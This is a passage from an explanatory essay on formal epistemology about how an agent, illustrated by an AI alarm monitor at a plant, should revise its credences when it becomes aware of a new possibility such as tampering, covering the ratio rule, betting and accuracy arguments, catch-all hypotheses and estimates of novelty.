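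Pettigrew defends this as what the person would have done if they had known of all four views from the start. Maximum entropy, the rule that Fuchs and colleagues tested, would also assign a quarter to each view if the person had no other information. A natural objection is that ordoliberals are a subcategory of liberals, just as lions are one species within a genus, so they shouldn't count equally with conservatives. Pettigrew replies that political movements compete to be recognized as major categories, so whether a view counts as a category or a subcategory doesn't indicate how many people hold it.

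The reply works for politics, but an even split is still hard to accept as a general policy. If the person also learned of two kinds of conservative, there would be five views, and the credence in "liberal" would fall from 1/2 to 2/5. That credence would depend on how finely the person had subdivided each category. Pettigrew's example shows that changing the ratio can be reasonable when the old credences rested only on the number of options. But the monitor's credences rest on records or failure rates, and learning to distinguish leaks in the main from leaks at a joint doesn't make leaks more common.

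### Attempts to save the rule

A defender of the ratio rule can say that new propositions have replaced the old ones. Before Einstein, physicists could wonder whether everyone would measure the same speed of light, however fast they were moving. The defender could say that special relativity gave them a new version of that hypothesis and left their credence in the old version unchanged. Steele and Stefánsson call this move ad hoc. The physicists would say that they had been considering the same hypothesis all along, and a model of their outlook should respect that. Mahtani adds that if every discovery replaced all the old propositions, the rule would have no ratios left to preserve.

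Another defense divides the change into two steps. The agent first becomes aware of the new possibilities and keeps all its ratios, then changes them by learning something in the ordinary way. The filmgoer would first add the two levels of difficulty while keeping thrillers at 0.5, and only then raise thrillers to 0.7. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens between the steps for the filmgoer to learn from, so the second step would be "an odd, spontaneous learning event". The defense doesn't help in the shower example either. Mahtani notes that if the first step gives the other tenant a credence of 0, conditionalization can't raise it in the second.

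But sometimes the agent does learn something. Piermont observes that anyone who becomes aware of a possibility also learns that they had been unaware of it. In his example, a card player thinks his opponent is irrational because her moves make no sense under the rules he knows. He then discovers that the game has two variants. Nobody tells him the rules of either, but he now thinks it much more likely that she is playing well by the rules she has in mind. The existence of a second variant is evidence about her, and a second step could take it into account. The filmgoer's credence, however, changes because she connects things she already believed. That she had overlooked the difficulty of the language is no evidence about thrillers. Steele and Stefánsson's objection is therefore convincing in her case, but not against every two-step account.

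Romanovskiy is also less dismissive. He thinks a precise account of the second step would answer the complaint that it has no motivation, though the account would have to cover both of Jill's cases. Separating the two steps also carries a practical risk for an AI, because a monitor that acts after the first step would rely on 0.54 and 0.36 when its records support 0.50 and 0.40.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates two stages. In awareness revision, the agent works out how its old propositions correspond to its new ones. In belief extension, it assigns credences, and the ratio rule applies only at this stage. Roussos argues that Mahtani's cases go wrong because people apply the rule before they have worked out how the propositions correspond.

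Romanovskiy explains how an embedding, a device from Roussos's earlier work, can help. An embedding maps each old proposition to exactly one new proposition, never maps two to the same one, and preserves "and" and "or". It need not preserve "not", because "not a leak" covers more once tampering is included as a possibility. The ratio rule then compares the old credence in a proposition with the new credence in the proposition it maps to.

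For the guest in the flat, "Bob" and "tenant" were originally the same possibility, so the map has to send them both to the same place. Sending them to "Bob" keeps the landlord and Bob equal and leaves room for the other tenant. For the coin, the map should send the old "tails", which was the same as "lion", to "lion or Stonehenge". Heads then stays at 0.5. The alarm also has two possible maps:

| The old "sensor fault" becomes | Sensor fault | Leak | Tampering |
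|---|---|---|---|
| "Sensor fault" | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| "Sensor fault or tampering" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The first embedding suits the separate failure rates, and the second suits the repair records. Both satisfy the definition of an embedding, so the mathematics doesn't determine which to use. Roussos leaves the choice to the agent and recommends making it conservatively, keeping earlier reasoning about how the possibilities fit together unless the discovery disturbs it. He works this out for a special case and calls the proposal partial. It improves on the bare rule because the agent has to decide what its old categories meant before it calculates anything.

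The rule fails for the filmgoer and in Jill's first case under any natural map. Romanovskiy considers mapping the old "Middle Ages" to "high or late Middle Ages" alone, so that the rule wouldn't apply to the early Middle Ages. But the early Middle Ages are plainly part of the Middle Ages, and the only reason to leave them out would be to protect the rule.

### Checking whether the newcomer matters

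Economists still use the ratio rule in models where a discovery only adds items to a list. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) assumes it for a principal, the party who designs a contract, when the principal becomes aware of more types of people who might accept. But even economists sympathetic to the rule have begun to loosen it. In a preliminary note, Schipper (2025) considers an agent who has several candidate priors and acts on the one in which she has the most confidence. When she becomes aware of something new, she revises each prior by the ratio rule and also revises her confidence in each, so she may then act on a different prior.

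Suppose the monitor slightly prefers credences of 0.6 in a sensor fault and 0.4 in a leak to a rival estimate of 0.3 and 0.7. If learning about tampering reverses that preference, the ratio of fault to leak changes from 3:2 to 3:7, even though the ratio within each estimate stays the same. Schipper suggests that a rule of this kind may suit ideas that transform a person's outlook.

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the ratio rule is reasonable when a discovery is irrelevant to the two propositions in question. Since their formal condition fails for the coin and for the repair records, an agent needs another way to check for relevance. Bayes' theorem provides one when the agent knows what its credences rest on. Let E be the evidence it already has, and let the base rate of a hypothesis be its probability before E. Then

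P(A | E) / P(B | E) = (base rate of A / base rate of B) × (P(E | A) / P(E | B)).

A discovery can change the ratio on the left only by changing at least one of the four numbers on the right. In the surprise party, the probability of an evening visit between warm friends goes up. In the repair records, the base rate of sensor faults goes down. None of the four numbers changes for the landlord and Bob, or for the monitor with separate failure rates. If the agent checks all four and finds no reason to revise any of them, it should keep the ratio.

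Romanovskiy suggests treating violations of the ratio rule as a signal that the agent set up its problem badly and should restructure it. This signal is hard to use alone, because an agent that always follows the rule will never see a violation, but the agent can also check the four numbers. If one of them changes in a known way, as when Jill corrects the length of the Middle Ages, the agent can recalculate. If the discovery undermines the method that produced the numbers, Romanovskiy advises gathering more information before setting new credences.

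An agent that can't trace its credences to their sources has little choice but to keep the old ratio for now. It can still check whether the new explanation could have produced evidence that it had attributed to an old one. The monitor, for example, would go back to the 60 alarms after which the crew found no damage.

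## Can betting or accuracy arguments settle the rule?

The counterexamples to the ratio rule depend on disputable judgments about particular cases. Pettigrew therefore turns to several existing arguments that an agent who learns something should conditionalize on it, and asks what each implies when the agent thinks of a new possibility without learning anything.

In the betting arguments, an agent with credence p in a proposition should treat p as a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. Suppose the monitor has credence 0.4 in a leak, but its way of updating would raise this to at least 0.5 whatever it learned. It would sell a bet on a leak for 0.40 today and buy it back for at least 0.50 tomorrow, losing at least 0.10 whether or not the pipe leaks. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

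Other arguments concern accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared distance between a credence and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. If the monitor's credence in a leak is 0.4, its expected penalty for adopting a credence q is

0.4 × (1 − q)² + 0.6 × q².

This is 0.24 when q is 0.4 and higher for every other value of q, such as 0.25 when q is 0.5. A measure is strictly proper if, as here, agents with coherent credences always expect their own credences to score best.

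When an agent gains evidence, all six of the arguments that Pettigrew examines support conditionalization. When its awareness grows, they support three different rules:

| What the argument compares | What it requires when awareness grows |
|---|---|
| Expected practical value of plans for updating | Nothing |
| Expected accuracy of plans for updating | Nothing |
| Sure losses from a prior and a plan together | The prior must be a mixture of the possible later credences |
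| Sure losses of accuracy from a prior and a plan together | The same |
| Expected accuracy of the new credences themselves | Keep the old credences in a refinement; nothing in an expansion |
| Expected practical value of the new credences themselves | The same |

### Planning for what nobody has thought of

Peter Brown proved in 1976 that no plan for updating has higher expected utility than conditionalization, judged by the agent's prior, whatever decision the agent faces later. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved the same for expected accuracy in 2006. A plan is a set of conditional instructions, such as "if the gauge shows low pressure, raise the credence in a leak to 0.86". The monitor can make this plan before it reads the gauge, but it can't plan what to believe if it ever thinks of tampering, because it would have to think of tampering to make that plan.

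Pettigrew has two replies. First, a plan can be a disposition, and people can be disposed to react in a certain way to something they have never imagined. Second, a plan can be a standard that an outside assessor uses to judge whether the agent's actual change of mind fits any plan it could rationally have adopted.

The focus on dispositions suits an AI well. The monitor's designers can decide how its credences will change when any possibility is added to its list, even one that neither they nor the monitor has thought of, such as tampering. They can also run copies of the monitor, suggest a different possibility to each and record how each copy's credences change.

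But the arguments about expected value still fail, because calculating the plan's expected value also requires knowing which credences it would produce in each state. The monitor's old states can specify what the gauge will show, but none specifies whether an engineer will mention tampering. The plan's expected value is therefore undefined, and the arguments don't rule out any new credences.

Pettigrew considers a way around this that comes from Alejandro Pérez Carballo. An assessor could calculate with a larger set of credences that agrees with the agent's prior and also covers the ways its awareness might grow. The best plan would then be to leave every old credence unchanged. Pettigrew objects that this begs the question, since it assumes that the assessor must judge the plan using credences that agree with the prior. His objection is especially strong for an AI, because designers have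 their own credences and may know that the monitor's are poor.

### A prior that averages what may follow

Pettigrew adapts two arguments about sure losses, one from David Lewis and one that he developed with R. A. Briggs. Both apply to the prior and the plan together. They conclude that the prior must be a mixture, or weighted average, of the credences that the plan might produce. Otherwise, the agent is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and some other combination of prior and plan would have been more accurate however things turned out.

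The requirement still permits very odd plans. Suppose someone gives a credence of 1/2 each to their friend Jan being on the left and on the right, and has this plan:

| Discovery | Credence in left | Credence in right |
|---|---|---|
| The left includes socialists and communists | 3/12 + 2/12 = 5/12 | 7/12 |
| The right includes social and fiscal conservatives | 7/12 | 2/12 + 3/12 = 5/12 |

The two rows average to 1/2 in each column, so the plan passes. But learning that the left has two branches is no reason to think Jan is less likely to be on the left.

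If the plan is only a standard that an assessor applies, the requirement permits almost any response to a refinement. Suppose the monitor learns to distinguish leaks in the main from leaks at a joint, and its credence in a leak jumps from 0.4 to 0.9. An assessor can imagine that some other discovery would have lowered that credence to 0.3. If the assessor gives the actual discovery a weight of 1/6 and the imagined one 5/6, the average is 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40, which matches the original credence as required.

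Designers who can test the monitor can try the other discoveries on copies of it instead of imagining them. If they try a hundred refinements and every one raises the credence in a leak above 0.4, any weighted average of the results will also be above 0.4. They then have a reason to change either the prior or the disposition.

Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, proves a theorem that explains why such a test is useful. A prior is a weighted average of the possible later credences exactly when the change could be conditionalization in some richer space of propositions, which the agent need not be able to express. Huttegger applies this to an automaton described by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, whose engineer sees its credences change but finds no proposition that accounts for the change. The automaton may be conditionalizing in a machine language that the engineer can't read, but only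 if its credences meet the averaging requirement. Passing the test doesn't show that the automaton is learning, since the odd plan for Jan would pass too.

Pettigrew's odd plan involves refinements. For expansions, the requirement either rules out giving tampering any credence or doesn't constrain the monitor's response at all, depending on whether the monitor is sure to hear about tampering. The monitor's credence in "sensor fault or leak" was 1. Since no credence exceeds 1, an average of later credences can equal 1 only if every credence with positive weight is 1. A monitor that is sure to hear about tampering must therefore give it 0. If its credence in "sensor fault or leak" instead fell to 0.90 after the engineer's remark, it would pay 1.00 beforehand for a bet that pays 1 if there is a sensor fault or a leak, sell the bet afterward for 0.90, and lose 0.10 whatever had happened at the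 plant. But if the remark might never come, all the weight can go to the case in which the monitor hears nothing and keeps its old credences, so the requirement allows any response to the remark.

An agent that has set aside some credence for what it hasn't thought of can avoid this problem. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) study agents that refine their options by examining them more closely, and they treat the discovery of a wholly new option as a refinement of a catch-all. They replace the ratio rule with the condition that probability be preserved in expectation. Under this condition, a monitor with credence 0.4 in a leak can think that further reflection is equally likely to lower that to 0.3 or raise it to 0.5. But if it expects to reach 0.5 on average, its credence should already be 0.5. The condition seems right for an agent that trusts its future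 judgment, and it doesn't require the agent to know what it will discover.

Some philosophers doubt that betting arguments can support principles of this kind. Under Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, an agent should defer to its own future credences. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that agents who violate this principle only seem to face a sure loss, because philosophers have considered too few gambling scenarios. If the same objection applies to the averaging requirement, the case for it depends on accuracy arguments alone.

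Avoiding sure losses is also a low standard. Catonini and Lanzani (2022), in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, show that an agent who applies Bayes' rule with the wrong probabilities for the evidence can avoid every sure loss and still lose on average, whatever the truth is. Suppose the monitor still trusts its second gauge, but the gauge is broken and shows low pressure half the time, whether there is a leak or a sensor fault. After a low reading, the monitor's credence in a leak is 0.86, so it pays 0.80 for a bet that pays 1 if there is a leak. After a normal reading, its credence in a sensor fault is 0.93, so it pays 0.80 for the same bet on a sensor fault. Whichever explanation is true, it gains 0.20 half the time and loses 0.80 half the time, an average loss of 0.30. Yet the monitor meets the requirement in the arguments about sure losses, because its prior is a mixture of its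 possible later credences.

### Keeping the old credences exactly

Dmitri Gallow's 2019 argument doesn't rely on plans. When an agent learns E, it stops caring how accurate it is in states where E is false, so Gallow gives every credence function a score of 0 in those states. The credences with the best expected score, calculated from the prior, are then the ones the agent gets by conditionalizing on E. A similar argument works for practical value.

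Suppose the monitor again learns to distinguish the two kinds of leak. The distinction eliminates no possibilities, so the scoring stays the same and 0.4 is still the best credence in a leak. Pettigrew calls the resulting rule Conservatism. Like Bradley's formula, it forbids the filmgoer's change of mind and the even split between four political views, so Pettigrew thinks the argument proves too much.

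The argument proves nothing about expansion. The formula for the monitor's expected penalty has one term for a leak and another for a sensor fault. Adding tampering as a possibility requires a third term, and the old credences don't determine its weight.

Using accuracy to determine the new credences as well would require comparing credences over different sets of propositions, and Carr's *Epistemic Expansions* explains why this is hard. Suppose an agent has credence 0.8 in one truth and considers forming a credence of 0.6 in another. The Brier penalties are 0.04 and 0.16. If the penalties are added, any new opinion that isn't perfectly accurate counts against the agent. Averaging them also makes this agent worse off, because its average penalty rises from 0.04 to 0.10. Under either method, an agent could get a perfect score by having opinions only about things of which it is certain, such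 as logical truths. If the agent instead earns points for how far its credences are from being completely wrong, nearly every new opinion improves its total, even a foolish one. A designer who trained the monitor on total penalties would reward it for having no opinion about tampering, unless the scoring covered a fixed list of questions.

### When the old credences lose their authority

Gallow uses the prior to judge the new credences. Pettigrew argues that the prior has this authority only while the agent still holds it. He assumes permissivism, the view that the same evidence can allow more than one rational set of credences. If that is right, an agent's prior may be no more rational than many others, and it has authority only because it is the agent's own.

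Illness, grief or political upheaval can make people reconsider their beliefs. Pettigrew thinks a new possibility can do the same. His most dramatic example is Bertrand Russell's hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago, complete with our memories. New evidence has this effect less often, because people have usually already considered that they might receive it.

An expansion can also expose a flaw in the old credences by showing that they supported a set of bets that could lose money but couldn't make any. Pettigrew shows this with an argument originally due to Abner Shimony. Suppose someone gives a credence of 1/3 each to Jan being liberal, centrist or conservative. For each view, they will pay £1 for a bet that returns £3 if Jan holds it. The three bets cost £3 in total, so the person breaks even if Jan holds any of these views. But if Jan is a leftist, a possibility they had overlooked,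 they lose all £3.

The monitor has the same problem. It would pay 6 for a bet that returns 10 if there is a sensor fault, and 4 for a bet that returns 10 if there is a leak. If it bought both, it would break even in either case but lose the full 10 if the cause was tampering.

Pettigrew regards this as a weaker kind of betting argument, since the loss is possible but not certain. It gives the monitor a reason to lower its old credences but doesn't determine how far or in what proportion. Any coherent credences avoid the problem if each of the three possibilities gets more than 0, including 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10; 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10; and even 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98.

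Usually only some credences lose their authority. Someone who realizes that Jan might be a leftist has no reason to reconsider how many white rhinos are left in the wild. According to Pettigrew, credences tend to lose their authority when the agent realizes that the same evidence would have led it to different credences had it known of the new possibility from the start. The agent can then adopt new ones, perhaps by choosing new priors and conditionalizing on all its evidence.

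This test gives the sensible result for the monitor that relied on repair records. The monitor can no longer rely on its credence in a sensor fault, but it can keep its credence in a leak at 0.40.

Pettigrew uses the test to describe when people abandon their credences, and he denies that any norm governs when they should. But a designer has to give the monitor some rule for when to stop relying on its prior. The test could serve as that rule, provided the monitor has kept the evidence behind its credences.

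Without such a norm, an agent may also change its credences for no reason, which seems bad for accuracy. Suppose an agent's credence in rain tomorrow is 0.4 in the morning and 0.6 in the evening, though it has learned nothing in between. Its Brier penalties total 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. With a credence of 0.5 at both times, the total would have been 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Pettigrew replies that by evening the agent can no longer change its morning credence. Staying at 0.4 would be more accurate than moving to 0.6 if it doesn't rain and less accurate if it does, so the move need not be irrational.

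Pettigrew concedes that someone who could choose all their credences in advance would be irrational to choose the change from 0.4 to 0.6. Designers who fix an AI's dispositions can rule out such changes in advance, so they should let its credences change only in response to evidence or a new possibility.

### If the evidence fixes the right credences

Impermissivists hold that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences. An agent that becomes aware of a new possibility should therefore adopt whatever credences its evidence supports over the new list, regardless of its old credences. Impermissivists thus reject this discussion's assumption that agents need a separate rule for changing their credences, whether they are learning or becoming aware of new possibilities. On this view, the monitor need not preserve a ratio of three to two.

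Such a view has practical appeal for designers because two copies of the monitor with the same evidence and the same list would always agree, even if one had learned about tampering a year before the other. Under permissivism, the two copies might disagree indefinitely and both be reasonable.

The designer still needs a way to calculate what the evidence supports. Some impermissivists, following Timothy Williamson, appeal to evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly the evidence supports each proposition. Others recommend maximum entropy, whose answers, like the even split over Jan's politics, depend on how finely the agent divides its options. Even if the repair records fix the credence in a leak at 0.40, splitting tampering into tampering by outsiders and tampering by employees raises its total credence from 0.30 to 0.40. So a designer who uses this method must first decide which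 distinctions to include.

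## How much credence should a new possibility get?

Most of the examples so far have given tampering a credence of 0.10, but nothing yet supports that number. Neither the ratio rule nor the arguments about betting and accuracy determine what it should be. But the monitor has some relevant information. Its history shows how often alarms have had causes that nobody had listed, and its stored data may fit tampering better than they fit a leak or a sensor fault.

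### Credence held back for "something else"

The monitor could have held some credence back from the start. Suppose it gives 0.03 to the alarm having a cause it hasn't thought of, and divides the other 0.97 as before, with 0.582 for a sensor fault and 0.388 for a leak. When the engineer mentions tampering, the monitor takes tampering's credence out of the 0.03, perhaps moving 0.02 and leaving 0.01 for causes it still hasn't thought of. The credences for a sensor fault and a leak don't change.

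Philosophers call the hypothesis that holds this reserve the catch-all. Savage raised the idea in a discussion among statisticians published in 1962. George Barnard objected that the probabilities of hypotheses can add up to 1 only if somebody has listed every hypothesis that might explain the data, and that nobody can. A statistics blog later reprinted his remarks as *The “catch-all” factor* (Barnard, 2015).

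Abner Shimony, who named the catch-all in 1970, advised against assigning it a number. He held that each investigation has its own "local" universe of hypotheses that people have seriously proposed, and that the laws of probability apply within it. In 1992, Earman described each later theory as getting its initial credence by "shaving off" a piece of the catch-all's. He was not satisfied with this picture, partly because successive theories would get smaller and smaller pieces.

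The usual objection is that the catch-all predicts nothing. To conditionalize, the monitor needs to know how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and "something I have not thought of" doesn't determine a probability for anything. Wesley Salmon, a philosopher of science, wrote of the catch-all's "utter intractability". For example, the two old explanations gave the camera footage of a stranger turning a valve an average probability of 1.4 in a million. If the catch-all gives the footage a probability of one in a million, the credence in the catch-all falls from 0.03 to about 0.02. If it gives one in a thousand, the credence rises to about 0.96. The content of the catch-all favors neither figure, so the monitor can't use the footage to test it.

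Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, respond by leaving both numbers blank. They write τ for the prior of the catch-all and x for the probability it gives to the evidence E. The monitor's credence in a leak after learning E is then

P(leak | E) = (1 − τ) × 0.4 × P(E | leak) / P(E),

where P(E) depends on τ and x and so has no definite value. But the formula for a sensor fault contains the same 1 − τ and the same P(E), and both cancel when the monitor compares the two explanations:

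P(leak | E) / P(sensor fault | E) = (0.4 × P(E | leak)) / (0.6 × P(E | sensor fault)).

Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend that an agent ignore the catch-all most of the time and reason as if the truth were on its list. When somebody proposes a new hypothesis, the agent brings the catch-all back, takes a definite prior from it for the new hypothesis, and recalculates. They accept that such an agent can say only what it would believe if its list were complete. The monitor can use those beliefs to decide whether to test the sensor before digging up the pipe, but not whether to pay for a guard as well, because the value of a guard depends on how likely it is that the pipe and the sensor are both fine.

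### Does the catch-all deserve its bad name?

de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that the objection confuses not knowing what a hypothesis says with knowing nothing about it. Someone receives a wrapped book and can think of only two kinds, novels and poetry collections. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to expect something else, without being able to say what. Similarly, physicists who know how many successful theories their predecessors had to abandon have a reason to doubt the current ones.

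De Canson adds that ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard to assess. A recipient who has never discussed novels or poetry with the giver may have no idea which the gift is more likely to be. If this difficulty were a reason to exclude a hypothesis, Bayesians would have to exclude many they routinely use.

She also thinks a standard Bayesian agent must include a catch-all, because its credences must cover the negation of every proposition it considers. An agent that considers "the book is a novel or a poetry collection" must therefore also consider "the book is neither", which is a catch-all. When the recipient later learns about short stories, "neither" splits into "short stories" and "something else".

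De Canson concludes that all awareness growth is refinement. On this view, the monitor should have had "neither a sensor fault nor a leak" on its list all along, so adding tampering refines that possibility rather than expanding the hypothesis space. One advantage is that the old propositions keep their meanings. "There is no leak" covers tampering both before and after the engineer's remark, so nobody has to work out which new proposition corresponds to the old one.

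Romanovskiy is more skeptical of the catch-all hypothesis. He argues that it should have no definite prior or likelihood, so he prefers Wenmackers and Romeijn's version. But he also thinks the arguments for always including a catch-all fail.

De Canson has the better case about the prior, since an agent can learn how often its lists turn out to be incomplete. The likelihood is harder to estimate. Knowing the giver's tastes helps the recipient estimate the probability of "something else", but not how heavy the parcel would be if it were something else. The monitor could make a rough estimate from past alarms whose causes were new at the time. If half of them came with a certain kind of odd reading, it could set the catch-all's likelihood for such a reading at about one half. This estimate would be poor with only a handful of such alarms, but it would still be based on evidence.

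### Estimating the share from experience

Suppose the plant's operator has a log of 200 alarms, and engineers found the cause of each. Most of the causes recur, but six appear only once. How likely is the next alarm to have a cause that isn't in the log?

Take each alarm out of the log in turn and look for its cause among the other 199. The search succeeds for 194 alarms and fails for the six whose causes appear only once. A log of this length therefore misses the cause of one more alarm in about 6 cases out of 200, which suggests a share of 6 / 200 = 0.03 for new causes. In general,

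share for new causes ≈ number of causes seen exactly once / number of observations.

This is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It doesn't require guessing how many causes exist.

If every cause in the log has appeared at least twice, the Good-Turing estimate is 0, and a monitor that took this literally would again give no credence to new causes. The estimate also depends on correct diagnoses, because a crew that forces every case into two categories removes the evidence that a third exists. The plant's own repair records attribute all 100 alarms to leaks or sensor faults. Neither cause appears just once, so the estimate is 0 / 100 = 0, even if intruders caused ten of the alarms.

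An older rule never gives 0. Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838 that after n observations, the probability of something new is 1 / (n + 1). Later statisticians and biologists, who wanted to know how likely the next animal or gene was to be of an unknown kind, generalized this to

θ / (n + θ),

where a larger θ means that the agent expects more novelty. A cause that has already appeared m times gets probability m / (n + θ). These probabilities add up to 1, because the counts of the known causes add up to n.

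With θ fixed, this share depends only on the length of the log. A plant with six causes in 200 alarms gets the same figure as a plant with sixty. A version with a second parameter, α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, takes the number of discoveries into account. If k different causes have appeared so far,

P(new cause) = (αk + θ) / (n + θ), and P(a cause seen m times) = (m − α) / (n + θ).

The table applies these rules to the log of 200 alarms, assuming that it contains 15 different causes.

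| Rule | Calculation | Share for a new cause |
|---|---|---|
| Good-Turing, six causes seen once | 6 / 200 | 0.030 |
| De Morgan (θ = 1) | 1 / 201 | 0.005 |
| θ = 6 | 6 / 206 | 0.029 |
| θ = 1, α = 0.3 | (0.3 × 15 + 1) / 201 | 0.027 |

Sandy Zabell, whose 1992 and 1997 papers revived De Morgan's rule, showed which assumptions lead to the version with two parameters. Zabell assumed that the chance of something new depends only on the number of observations and the number of past novelties, and that the chance of a known cause depends only on the number of observations and how often that cause has occurred. Zabell also assumed that the order of events doesn't affect their probability. Under De Morgan's rule, for example, two alarms with the same cause followed by one with a new cause have probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, as do two alarms with different causes followed by a repeat of the second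 cause.

An agent can have a credence about a cause it can't name. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, describes events by whether each cause is new or the same as an earlier one. An agent that has never heard of tampering can still consider, and bet on, the event "the third alarm has a new cause, and the fifth alarm has the same cause as the third". Schipper gives conditions on an agent's choices among bets that hold exactly when its credences follow the two-parameter rule, and shows how to calculate θ and α from those choices.

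Schipper also connects these rules to reverse Bayesianism. When a new cause appears, the old causes' counts stay the same and only the denominator grows, so their probabilities keep the same ratios. This holds for De Morgan's rule and both generalizations, but not for every rule under which order is irrelevant. An agent that uses one of these three rules therefore has a definite probability for a new possibility as well as the fixed ratios, whereas Karni and Vierø supply only the ratios.

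Bets can be used to infer the parameters of an agent that already has opinions about novelty, but a log like the one above is more useful for choosing the monitor's parameters. The designer must also ask whether future alarms will resemble past ones, because new pumps can fail in new ways and an intruder who has read the log can choose a method that isn't in it. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people learn to recognize the situations in which they are likely to have overlooked something. A monitor could do this by keeping separate counts for new and old equipment.

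### Giving a newcomer credit for old evidence

The reserved share gives a starting credence for any new possibility. Once the monitor has a specific hypothesis, in this case tampering, it can check how well that hypothesis explains the evidence it already has.

Wenmackers and Romeijn illustrate this with a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that a dish is infected with probability 0.01 if the kitchen takes the proper precautions and 0.2 if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive, which has probability 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 for a careless one. By the usual rule, she should be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, in which case every test would be positive. If she gives the three hypotheses equal priors, contaminated strips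 are 1 / 0.00032 = 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

She goes back to the priors, adds the new hypothesis and recalculates with the old evidence, because conditionalizing again on the five results would have changed nothing. She doesn't need equal priors to reach her conclusion, since with a prior of 0.001, contaminated strips would still be about six times as probable as a careless kitchen.

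The example also shows why an agent should store raw data. The inspector had recorded five infected dishes, which was her interpretation of five positive tests. Contaminated strips can explain the positive tests but not infected dishes, so she could not have scored the new hypothesis correctly if she had kept only her interpretation.

The monitor can follow the same procedure. Suppose its sensor data show that the pressure returned to normal by itself after twenty minutes. A sensor fault and a leak each gave such a recovery a probability of 0.1, so it left the odds between them unchanged. An intruder who opened a valve and then closed it would produce one with probability 0.5. Tampering thus has five times the likelihood of the old mixture, the average of the old explanations weighted by their credences. If tampering gets the whole reserved share of 0.03,

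P(tampering | recovery) = (0.03 × 5) / (0.03 × 5 + 0.97 × 1) = 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.97) ≈ 0.13.

A sensor fault and a leak share the remaining 0.87 in their old proportion, which gives them about 0.52 and 0.35.

Giving tampering the whole 0.03 is generous, since that was the estimate for every cause missing from the list. Suppose the monitor gives tampering half of it and leaves 0.015 in the catch-all, and assigns the catch-all the same likelihood as the old explanations. Tampering then gets 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.985), or about 0.07. The old objection still applies, since the monitor has to choose some likelihood for the catch-all, but the choice matters less because the catch-all holds so little credence.

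### Hypotheses made to fit the data

The inspector got the idea of contaminated strips from the same results she then used to support it. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows how badly this double use of data can mislead an agent. Suppose a process produces a 1 with probability 0.9 and a 0 otherwise, and the agent's hypotheses include the true one. Ten typical results contain nine 1s and one 0, and the true hypothesis gives that exact sequence a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. Someone then proposes that the process was bound to produce those ten results in that order. This new hypothesis gives the data a probability of 1, so a prior of only 1/200 is enough to raise its credence above 1/10. If the proposal came after twenty typical results and listed all twenty, the same prior would give it a credence of about 0.77.

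A hypothesis that only lists past results gives no reason to trust its next prediction, yet the calculation scores it as if it had predicted them all correctly. Earman's worry about counting evidence twice applies here, because the AI uses the same data to form the hypothesis and then to confirm it.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's remedy is to treat a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past as well as the agent did, so the old evidence doesn't move its credence away from its prior. They take the idea from research on combining forecasters when some join late. Under this rule, the credence in tampering would stay at 0.03 until new evidence arrived, instead of rising to 0.13.

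The rule protects an agent against made-to-fit hypotheses, but it also ignores good evidence. The inspector would lose little by following it, because she can run a new test by pressing a strip against a clean plate. The monitor might have to wait days for another alarm, so it has a reason to check whether whoever proposed the hypothesis had used the data. If the engineer suggested tampering without having seen the pressure readings, the recovery is a fair test and the monitor can count it in full. If a language model read those readings and proposed "an intruder who opens the valve for exactly twenty minutes", the monitor should give the hypothesis no credit for matching the twenty minutes. A designer can enforce this by showing the model only half of the stored data and scoring its proposals on the other half.

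### Priors that include everything

Another defense is to charge hypotheses for their complexity. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed writing each hypothesis as a computer program that calculates the probabilities of future data. If the shortest such program is L bits long, the hypothesis gets a prior weight of about

2^(−L),

so each extra bit halves the weight. With a suitable way of writing programs, in which no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to no more than 1.

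This largely removes the advantage of a hypothesis that lists the data. Suppose the monitor has 20 readings that look like coin tosses. A program that reproduces them exactly has to contain them, which takes about 20 extra bits and reduces its prior weight by a factor of about a million. "Each reading is a coin toss" gives the sequence a probability of about one in a million, so the program fits the data about a million times better, and the two factors roughly cancel.

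In theory, Solomonoff's prior also solves the problem of missing hypotheses, because it includes every computable hypothesis from the start. Wenmackers and Romeijn mention it as a possible way to define the space of all hypotheses. An agent with this prior would never need to add tampering as a hypothesis, as long as some program described what tampering does to the readings.

No real agent can have such a prior in full. To calculate its predictions, the agent would have to know which of infinitely many programs ever produce an output, and no general method can determine that. Any prior the agent can calculate will leave something out, as Hilary Putnam argued in 1963. For any computable method of predicting a series of readings, each low or normal, we can construct a series in which every reading is the one the method rates less likely, or "low" if it rates them equally likely. A computer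 can generate this series by running the method, so a definite hypothesis describes it. Yet the method never gives the correct next reading a probability above one half, however many readings it has processed. Sterkenburg and de Heide cite Putnam among others when they write that an agent can't include every possible truth in its prior, "not even in theory".

Description length also depends on the programming language used. If "an intruder opened the valve" takes seven more bits in one language than in another, its prior is 128 times lower in the first. Enough data will overcome any such difference, but a monitor interpreting a single alarm doesn't have enough. A designer can still apply the general idea that a new hypothesis with many specific details should start with a lower prior, without trusting the exact weights.

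### Setting the prior as it should have been

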